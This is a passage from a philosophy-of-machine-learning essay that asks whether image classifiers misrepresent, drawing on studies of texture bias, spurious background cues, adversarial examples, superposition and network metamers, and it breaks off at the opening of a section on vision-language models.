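### Texture against shape

It is harder to separate a horse from its coat than from a tag. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, in 16 categories, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or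 the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network (CNN).

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 had learned a "texture-based representation" from ImageNet. When they trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings replaced the original textures, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. This is the first kind of repair, which changes the evidence available to the whole network.

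However, these pictures have no right answer, and the participants were told so. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin is a picture of neither a normal cat nor a normal elephant, so it is unclear what the target is and whether "elephant" is an error. The experiment shows which cue determines the response when shape and texture conflict. Concluding that the network's states represent texture, or that they misrepresent anything, requires a further inference.

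### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a forced choice between cues measures which one a network prefers, not how much it relies on either. For example, suppose a network's score for each animal is 1.2 if the texture matches, plus 1 if the shape matches. A cat with elephant skin scores 1.2 for "elephant" and 1 for "cat", so the network always chooses texture when the two cues conflict. But a cat with no recognisable texture scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, so the network still identifies it correctly even without texture.

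The forced-choice result suggests that this network's elephant score represents "elephant skin". The result with the texture suppressed suggests that it represents "elephant", since the score combines two kinds of evidence about elephants and gives one slightly more weight. Nobody would disagree about how the network behaves, so the dispute over texture bias is partly about which behaviour should determine what the score represents.

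Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of feature at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions.

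| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They also find faults in the earlier experiment. The textures kept some colour and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage with networks that add up local evidence. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

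But the new manipulations differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The gap between 79.5% and 27.6% therefore partly reflects how much of each feature they removed. Comparing people with networks is safer, since both saw the same pictures. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network relied on texture more than people do, even if it relied on local shape more than on texture.

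Whether relying on texture or background is a shortcut depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on aerial and satellite pictures and found that it depended much more on texture. For a category such as "field", a certain texture may be most of what makes the label correct, and a state that represents this texture isn't a proxy for anything else.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches for expressing their results as ratios. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%, although the first can hardly use either cue. When they let CNNs choose from all their ImageNet labels instead of a short list, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. It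 matched neither in about three-quarters of cases, so "the network represented the cat as an elephant" would usually be wrong even as a description of the output.

Kim and colleagues' own test uses separate pictures for shape and texture. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. ImageNet-trained CNNs identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, which suggests that they have usable information about both.

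Researchers still test models with conflicting cues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted towards shape. *BareBones* (2026) tests vision-language models more harshly by removing all colour and texture.

### Birds on the wrong background

Backgrounds are easier to study because a researcher can replace one without changing the object. For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds. According to *ExMap* (2024), they cut out each bird and pasted it onto either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). A network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most training pictures show the bird on the expected background,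 and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Did the network misrepresent the birds? Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of expected backgrounds. They then tested each network on birds with mixed backgrounds and on the same kinds of birds against plain grey:

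| Training pictures with the expected background | Worst-group accuracy, mixed backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that was given no birds on the wrong background during this training could recognise birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's scores were roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Given a duck in a forest, the network could therefore have accurate states for both the duck and the trees and still answer "landbird" because the trees affected the scores more.

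This favours the second reading, and so do the results of retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a standard network, using a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that such retraining works by shifting weight away from the neurons that respond to the misleading feature.

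However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their states for birds may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks used only the top half and got every picture wrong in at least one of the groups where the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still identify the item of clothing. It did much worse when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, perhaps because the digit was so much easier to learn that the network never developed good states for vehicles.

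*Last Layer Re-Training* gives an example of each situation. The right information was present but unused for coats and dresses, while much of it was missing for cars and trucks, so reweighting could not supply it. *Freeze then Train* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation in which standard training learns the intended feature only if that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the misleading one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the benefits of retraining shrank substantially on coloured digits when the make-up of the rarest group changed.

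Retraining the last layer seems to correct reliance on texture less well than reliance on background. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with random styles, the share of its answers that matched shape rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4%. If the first network already had good states for shape, and its last layer had merely given too much weight to accurate states for texture, we might expect a larger improvement.

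### Shortcuts without labels

A model can learn shortcuts before anyone chooses its categories. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn without class labels, either by matching images with captions or by recognising that two altered images come from the same original. They traced which parts of two images made a model treat them as similar. A medical version of CLIP treated two x-rays of patients with COVID-19 as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this model was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative scans from one of its two data sources, though the test included only 25 such scans.

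The general version of CLIP relied on text too. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its states to distinguish eight kinds of truck. When they added a logo to every test picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two models that had learned from altered copies of images, without captions, lost at most 0.3 points. However, these models responded to people in photographs of fish, and were less accurate when every photograph included a person.

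A state in CLIP that represents text works correctly by the standard of CLIP's own training, because text in a picture often helps to identify the caption. It became a shortcut only when someone built a truck classifier on it. It would be strange to say that the state had always represented garbage trucks and was false whenever the logo appeared on a fire engine. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, after which the classifier scored 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. This change worked well for trucks, but it would presumably harm an application that needs to read signs.

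### States that do the work of a concept

Both readings assume that the states have some content. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts this. For Boge, a concept is a fairly stable mental representation that can be revised and combined with others. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine its representation of that dog with two different concepts. A functional concept proxy is a state that plays all the causal roles of a concept in some set of tasks, but not in at least one task outside that set.

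Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off units that matched trees, trees disappeared from the pictures, so these units functioned partly like a concept of trees. But other units in such a network produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those off. Nobody with a concept of beds would connect beds with such smudges. Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels, and that its states had no content of their own.

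This gives a third reading of shortcuts, on which the network represented neither a horse nor a horse-like coat. It had a state that could replace the concept of a horse for ordinary photographs, but not when the task changed, as with the Ferrari with a source tag and the duck in a forest. Boge connects misguided proxies with the Clever Hans effect, but allows that proxies can also work well by tracking features for which people have no concept.

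The smudges are weak evidence that the other units lack content, though, since a system can have some faulty or meaningless states without all of them being meaningless. Boge's standard for a concept is also higher than the standard for misrepresentation. H needs a correctness condition to be false of a cow, but it doesn't need to combine with other representations as the dog's does. Freiesleben (2023) is more willing to attribute concepts to networks, and concludes that they may learn both human and non-human concepts, but that single units do not represent them.

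Someone who rejects Boge's conclusion about content can still use the notion of a proxy. Suppose researchers claim that a state is a proxy for "horse" on photographs taken in pastures. They can test this claim by changing the photographs, and it specifies the range over which the label can be trusted. It leaves open what, if anything, the state means.

### When training never separated the properties

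Suppose that every training picture of a waterbird shows water and every picture of a landbird shows land. One network learns to use only the bird, and another only the background. Both label every training picture correctly, and they could have exactly the same loss on each one. The pictures, labels and loss therefore don't determine whether a state in either network represents waterbirds or water.

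Theories of content can still distinguish the two networks, though in different ways. On Neander's theory, a state's content depends on the property that the earlier layers respond to, so the first network has a state for waterbirds and the second has a state for water. When a landbird appears on a lake, the second network's state is accurate and only its label is wrong. A researcher applying this theory would need experiments like those of Burgert or Kirichenko and colleagues, since both networks have the same training history.

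A theory based on what later layers need might give both states the same content. But in training, the label "waterbird" was correct whenever the image showed water, just as it was whenever the image showed a waterbird. To choose between water and waterbirds as the content, we have to ask why the labels were correct. They depended on the bird's species, so a duck in a forest would have been labelled "waterbird" if the training set had included one. On this view, the second network's state means "waterbird" and is false of the landbird on the lake. However, the network has never been sensitive to birds at all, and Millikan requires some such sensitivity in the layers that produce a state.

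Shea's theory also leaves open whether the network represents birds or water, because correlation with either one explains the network's success in training equally well. The designer's aim can settle the question, since the designer wanted a bird classifier. Engineers face a practical version of this problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes bird and background correlate perfectly in Waterbirds, which removes the counterexamples that standard repairs such as last-layer retraining depend on. Engineers then cannot tell from the training labels which feature was intended, so they need another source for that information.

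Most real datasets contain a few exceptions, but these may not determine the content either. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network correctly labelled all its training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of the test pictures in the group where it did worst. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning to give the bird more weight than the background. In a theory that explains content by training, content would therefore have to depend on whether the exceptions changed the state in question, and not only on whether the dataset included them.

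## Are adversarial examples misrepresentations?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, a set of slides from a 2014 reading group, describes some of the first ones. A network labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes too small to notice. Nobody can see what caused these errors, whereas people can see a source tag or a pasture once they know to look for it.

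To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an image $x$ and searches for the nearest image $x'$ that receives a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the wrong label, and $d$ measures the size of the change, for example as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. Alternatively, the attacker can search for the change of a fixed size that raises the loss most. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This is roughly the reverse of training, which changes the weights to lower the loss.

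Suppose that unit P in the farm network, which responds to high-contrast patches, is a weighted sum over a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and every weight is either 0.003 or −0.003. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by one step and brightens the rest by one step. Each change has a negligible effect on P, but all 50,176 together lower it by 50,176 × 0.003 ÷ 255, or about 0.59. For a patched cow in daylight, P falls from 0.8 to 0.21 and H rises from 0 to 0.67. The horse score is then 1.34, which exceeds the fixed cow score of 1. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each step at random, P would typically have changed by less than 0.003.

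Real networks show the same contrast between crafted changes and noise. In the 2014 slides, crafted changes averaging 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise averaging 0.1 left it at 51%. Other networks, with different designs or training data, also misclassified the crafted images much more often than the noisy ones. This would be hard to explain if each network had merely memorised quirks of its own training set.

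If H means "large body without visible patches", it was accurate about the cow at dusk but is false of the attacked cow, whose patches are visible. H is accurate about the attacked cow only if its content is a property of the pixels that we have no word for. Whether an adversarial example is a misrepresentation therefore depends on what, if anything, such a pattern of pixels represents for the network.

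### Counterfactual explanations have the same form

Some researchers solve the same optimisation problem to explain decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000, the explanation might be that it would have approved the loan for an income of £45,000. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) ask why this counterfactual seems to explain the decision, while an equally valid one about pixels seems bizarre.

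Browne and Swift consider two replies from the researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations. The first is that adversarial attacks use a poor measure of distance, because they spread tiny changes over many variables when a good explanation would mention only a few. But other researchers had found that changing a single pixel was usually enough to produce some wrong label, and "this pixel should have been redder" explains nothing either. The second reply is that altered images are not possible images. Browne and Swift answer that people manipulate images all the time, and that some adversarial images still work when printed and photographed.

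Their own answer is that the variables differ in meaning. The applicant understands income and might consider it relevant to a loan, whereas the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. They suggest that counterfactuals about hidden units could explain a label if researchers knew what the units meant. In their imaginary example, the model labels an image "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. The model would have labeled the image "car" if the activation had been 0.87.

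However, knowing what a unit usually responds to isn't enough. The network would have answered "cow" for the attacked cow if P had been 0.8 instead of 0.21. Translating this as "the network would have answered 'cow' if the animal had had visible patches" makes the explanation false, because the animal did have visible patches. To fix the translation, we have to say that P *represented* the patches as absent. The content description therefore seems to add something here, provided that P does represent patches.

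### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggested that networks respond correctly to patterns that are present in photographs and predict the labels, but that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, a feature is useful if

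$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and it is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

For instance, if a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.5 and an attacker can always lower that agreement by 0.8, its worst-case average is −0.3. The feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using it, because the loss does not include the effect of an attacker.

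In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such features from a training set. They began with a robust network, which had learned from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training photograph in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image the training photograph's label. New networks trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks on natural photographs much better than usual. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on how networks learn.

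The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network gave it some target label, and then made the target its official label. A person would see, for example, a set of normal dogs labelled "cat". They chose the targets in two ways, either at random or by a fixed rule under which every dog became a cat, every cat became something else, and so on. Finally, they trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on natural photographs with correct labels:

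| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result because, under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what people can see would learn to call dogs "cats" and would then get the natural photographs wrong. The new networks must have learned something else from the altered images that also holds in natural ones.

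The random targets are weaker evidence because they let some visible features leak in. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature does not predict random labels, but it becomes slightly predictive when an attack shifts it by 0.1 towards each new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, the leakage cannot help, because a cat relabelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so a model that learned from this feature would label cats as dogs in the test.

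### Learning from mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the natural test set.

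Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The first network's mistakes carry information about how it classifies images in general, so the second network can partly reconstruct the first. This can work even when the training images are of a different kind from the test images. Wallace had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

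Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like distillation happens, but deny that it is a rival explanation. Their results hold even when the second network has a different architecture, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights. It must be learning to use the same features, and those features would not help it classify natural photographs unless they were correlated with the correct labels there. They interpret Wallace's experiment the same way. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests a frog, which is often true.

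In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) gives a counterexample to the idea that copying any network's answers is enough. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit an accident of one classifier. They do not fool other networks, and they teach a new network nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such accidents exist, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

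The reply seems right about usefulness, but usefulness doesn't settle whether the network's states were accurate. If the cows among the farm network's 139 mistakes mostly had no visible patches and the horses mostly had some, a new network trained only on those mistakes and their wrong labels could learn that plain animals are horses, and it would do quite well on ordinary photographs. This would happen whether H meant "horse" and was false of those cows, or meant "no visible patches" and was true of them. A state that represents horses has to rely on some sign of horses, and it misrepresents when the sign occurs without a horse. So the network could have misrepresented the cow even if the pattern it relied on was real and predictive.

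Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since the altered image is the same as the original only by people's idea of similarity. The altered cow is still a cow by the standard of the designer's aim, though. The standard of the loss gives a less clear result. Responding to the hidden pattern lowered the loss in training, but only because the pattern accompanied the right label. On Shea's theory, the pattern's correlation with horses might explain the network's success, in which case H is false of the altered cow. If correlation with the pattern explains the success just as well, the altered image is another case in which training didn't determine the content.

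### What something looks like and what it looks like it is

People may be more sensitive to these patterns than the definition of an adversarial example suggests. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images made by a variety of methods and asked them to choose, from a list, the label a computer would most likely give each one. The participants picked the network's actual label much more often than they would have by chance. Elsayed and colleagues had already made altered images that fooled people who saw them only briefly.

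Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks model human judgements of similarity quite well but never learned to distinguish what something looks like from what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A person who points at the cloud and says "dog" has made no mistake, and perhaps the network hasn't either, if its state means "this looks like a dog". In that case, the user would be mistaken to read the label as a claim about what is there.

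Ordinary training does little to make a classifier distinguish "this is a dog" from "this looks like a dog". Nearly everything in its training photographs that looked like a dog was a dog, and it had no separate label for things that only looked like one. The experiment gives the "looks like" reading only limited support, because someone can pick the best label from a short list without thinking that the image looks much like the thing it names. The reading also fits strange, visible patterns better than it fits the attacked cow, which still looks like a cow to people.

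### Artefacts

Buckner argues that some of the hidden patterns might be artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that come from an interaction between an instrument and the world. In his view, the debate overlooks this option, with critics treating the patterns as noise and Ilyas and colleagues treating them as part of the data. The Doppler effect is an example of an artefact. It makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. The effect misleads a listener who takes the pitch to be a property of the horn, but someone who understands it can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do with radar.

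The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what might happen inside a network. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps to a new level, the sum overshoots that level before settling. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump. The overshoot is reliable evidence of where the jump is, but it is misleading about the signal's height. Buckner points out that it could help someone who wants the frequency of a heartbeat from an electrical recording, but could cause serious mistakes for someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

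The overshoot is accurate if the later part of a system uses it to represent the position of the jump, but inaccurate if the later part uses the same numbers to represent the height of the signal. A hidden pattern in an image classifier could work similarly. Suppose that the early layers turn the fine texture of horsehair into a regular distortion, which later layers use to recognise horses. An attacker who produces the distortion directly has created a false sign of a horse, much as a recording with a falling pitch can create a false impression of a passing train.

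The second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't rule this out. An artefact that horses regularly produce would predict the label "horse" in natural photographs, and a second network that processed images in a similar way could learn to use it. Buckner therefore recommends triangulation, which means applying methods with different weaknesses to the same data and trusting the patterns that all of them find. Ilyas and colleagues tried five architectures, and those that learned most from another network's altered images were also fooled most often by its adversarial examples. This suggests that several architectures pick up the same patterns, but architectures can share an artefact if they share the step that causes it.

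Buckner connects the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect the next one to be green. Goodman's pessimistic answer was that "green" is simply more entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine thought that evolution had given people a sense of which properties are worth tracking, because tracking them had helped their ancestors survive. The rivals to "horse" as the content of H have the same structure, since "horse or cow at dusk" also agrees with "horse" until someone photographs a cow at dusk.

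An attack is adversarial only if it changes the network's answer but not a human's, so non-robust features are by definition not among Quine's natural properties. Buckner doesn't conclude that they are illegitimate. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on the human sense of similarity, and networks do well at problems such as protein folding, where people may be unable to grasp the useful patterns. Some birds can distinguish colours that look identical to most humans, and those colours are still real. On this view, people's inability to see a pattern is weak evidence that a network's response to it is an error, so researchers also need to know where the pattern comes from.

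### Features that share neurons

A more recent account looks for the cause in how networks store information. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. If feature $i$ has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, and the activation $a_i$, then reading feature $j$ from the layer's total activation $h$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

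The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from all the others. Networks can tolerate interference because few features are active in any normal photograph. Suppose forty unrelated features, such as buckets, gates and clouds, each have a direction whose dot product with the horse direction is 0.05, and horse readings below 0.5 have no effect on later layers. A photograph with a bucket, a gate and a cloud, each with an activation of 1, gives a horse reading of 0.15. But an attacker who raises all forty activations to 0.3 produces a reading of 0.6, even though nothing has activated the horse feature itself.

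Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that their toy models' vulnerability to adversarial examples closely followed the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how much this explained in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause. It would explain why the altered pixels look like noise, since the attacker is activating many unrelated features. It might also explain why Ilyas and colleagues could train networks on altered images, since the interfering features are useful.

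Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. For one type of attack, the correlation between packing and vulnerability was about 0.99. Conversely, networks trained to resist attacks packed in fewer features, and the ordinary network they examined in detail had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. However, vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

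Gorton and Lewis have more limited evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody knows how to change superposition there directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that those versions have less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

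Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained networks to pass the evidence for each class through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, then identify the class with the most evidence. The best attack on such a network can be calculated from the directions of the classes, and gradient descent found very similar attacks, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

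The same experiment suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data did not determine how the classes were arranged, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last layer of vision transformers that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as one would predict from the directions of those classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. But the transformers were about equally easy to attack at every width, according to the survey *Feature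 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Something else must have made the wider ones vulnerable, perhaps interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Another prediction has less support. If superposition causes the vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that such training reduced the effective number of features by up to 60% when the network had ten classes to learn, but increased it by up to 100% when there were only two. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. The measure relies on sparse autoencoders and is only a proxy, but Gorton and Lewis's measure for ResNet18 is also a proxy.

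In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine superposition with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi built a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, to stand for robust and non-robust features. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. This is unsurprising, because the strong features were thirty times as large as the weak ones, and the permitted attacks, which were proportional to the average size of the whole input, were several times larger than any weak feature could be.

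The two accounts still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the image, which a small change can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features. When they forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks on the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

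If an attack works purely by interference, the horse reading rises even though the image contains no sign of a horse, visible to people or not. This is the simplest case of a false state, and it is hard to redescribe as an accurate response to something else. It is still unclear which state is false, however. The total activation might accurately record forty faint patterns that the attacker added to the image, in which case only the later layers' reading of it as "horse" is wrong.

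### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Networks also make the opposite mistake, in which a huge change to the image does not change the answer. The 2014 slides discuss a study by Nguyen and colleagues, who used evolutionary algorithms to create images that a network assigned to familiar classes with at least 99.6% confidence, but in which people could not recognise anything. Some of the images looked like static and others like abstract art.

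Researchers can look for the same failure inside a network by fixing the activations of a layer and searching for other images that produce them. If $g(x)$ is the layer's response to an image, they are looking for members of the set

$$\{\,x' : g(x') = g(x)\,\}$$

These images form an equivalence class because later layers process them identically. Vision scientists use the term "metamers" for different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Some mixtures of light are metamers for most people, but an animal with a fourth type of colour receptor could distinguish them.

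Large equivalence classes are unavoidable. If a layer computed only 512 weighted sums of 50,176 pixels, there would be at least 49,664 independent ways to change the image without affecting any of the sums. Large classes are also useful, because a network should recognize a horse wherever it stands in the picture. The size of a class matters less than whether the network ignores the same differences that people ignore.

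The matching procedure in the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues provides some evidence that ordinary networks do not. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The adjusted image tended to look more like the unrelated photograph it started from than like its target. If the starting photograph showed a truck and the target was a frog, the adjusted image would still look like a truck, but the ordinary network's last hidden layer would respond to it almost as it did to the frog. With the robust network, the adjusted images resembled their targets in subject.

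Such a pair of images shows that this layer does not separate frogs from everything else. Later layers cannot correct the mistake, since they receive nearly the same activations in both cases. A theory that bases content only on the present activations and their effects must give the layer's state the same content for both images. That content could be "frog", which is false of the truck, or some hidden pattern that the two images share.

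The equivalence class doesn't determine which of these it is. Reading the state as "frog or altered truck" would bring back the disjunction problem. Theories of content based on training or use can exclude the altered truck, so that classifying it as a frog is an error however many images like it there are.

Static raises a further difficulty because it may contain no object for the network to misrepresent. If the network's state means "there is a lion here", that state is false when the image is static. But a classifier has to divide its confidence among its labels, so if none of them means "nothing recognisable", part of the error is forced in Cummins's sense. The high confidence is not forced, since a network with 1,000 labels could have given each of them 0.1%.

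It also matters where in the network two images become equivalent. A probe on an earlier layer might easily separate the truck from the frog, in which case the network had the information and lost it in later layers. Broad classes also occur in biological networks. The 2014 slides describe a 1984 experiment on macaque neurons that respond selectively to faces. Some of these cells kept responding when the researchers rearranged the features of a face, drew bars across it, or showed the face of another species. Responding to another species' face might be correct and responding to rearranged features a mistake, but that depends on whether the cells' function is to detect faces in general, monkey faces, or only parts of faces.

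## Where do the false descriptions of vision-language models arise?

A vision-language model shown a picture of a horse edited to have five legs will often answer that the horse has four. This answer is false, but that doesn't show whether any internal state was false, or which one. Information about the legs passes through the vision encoder, the connector and the language model, and the mistake could begin in any of them.

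Inside the language model, attention moves information between positions in the sequence by determining how much each position draws on the others. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that the positions of the question's words come to hold information about the picture as a whole. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that some neurons a language model acquired from text alone respond to particular things in pictures, and that changing these neurons' activations can remove those things from the caption.

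### Encoders that miss a difference

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP, the encoder in most open vision-language models of the time, encodes almost identically. They compared encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and kept pairs that scored above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

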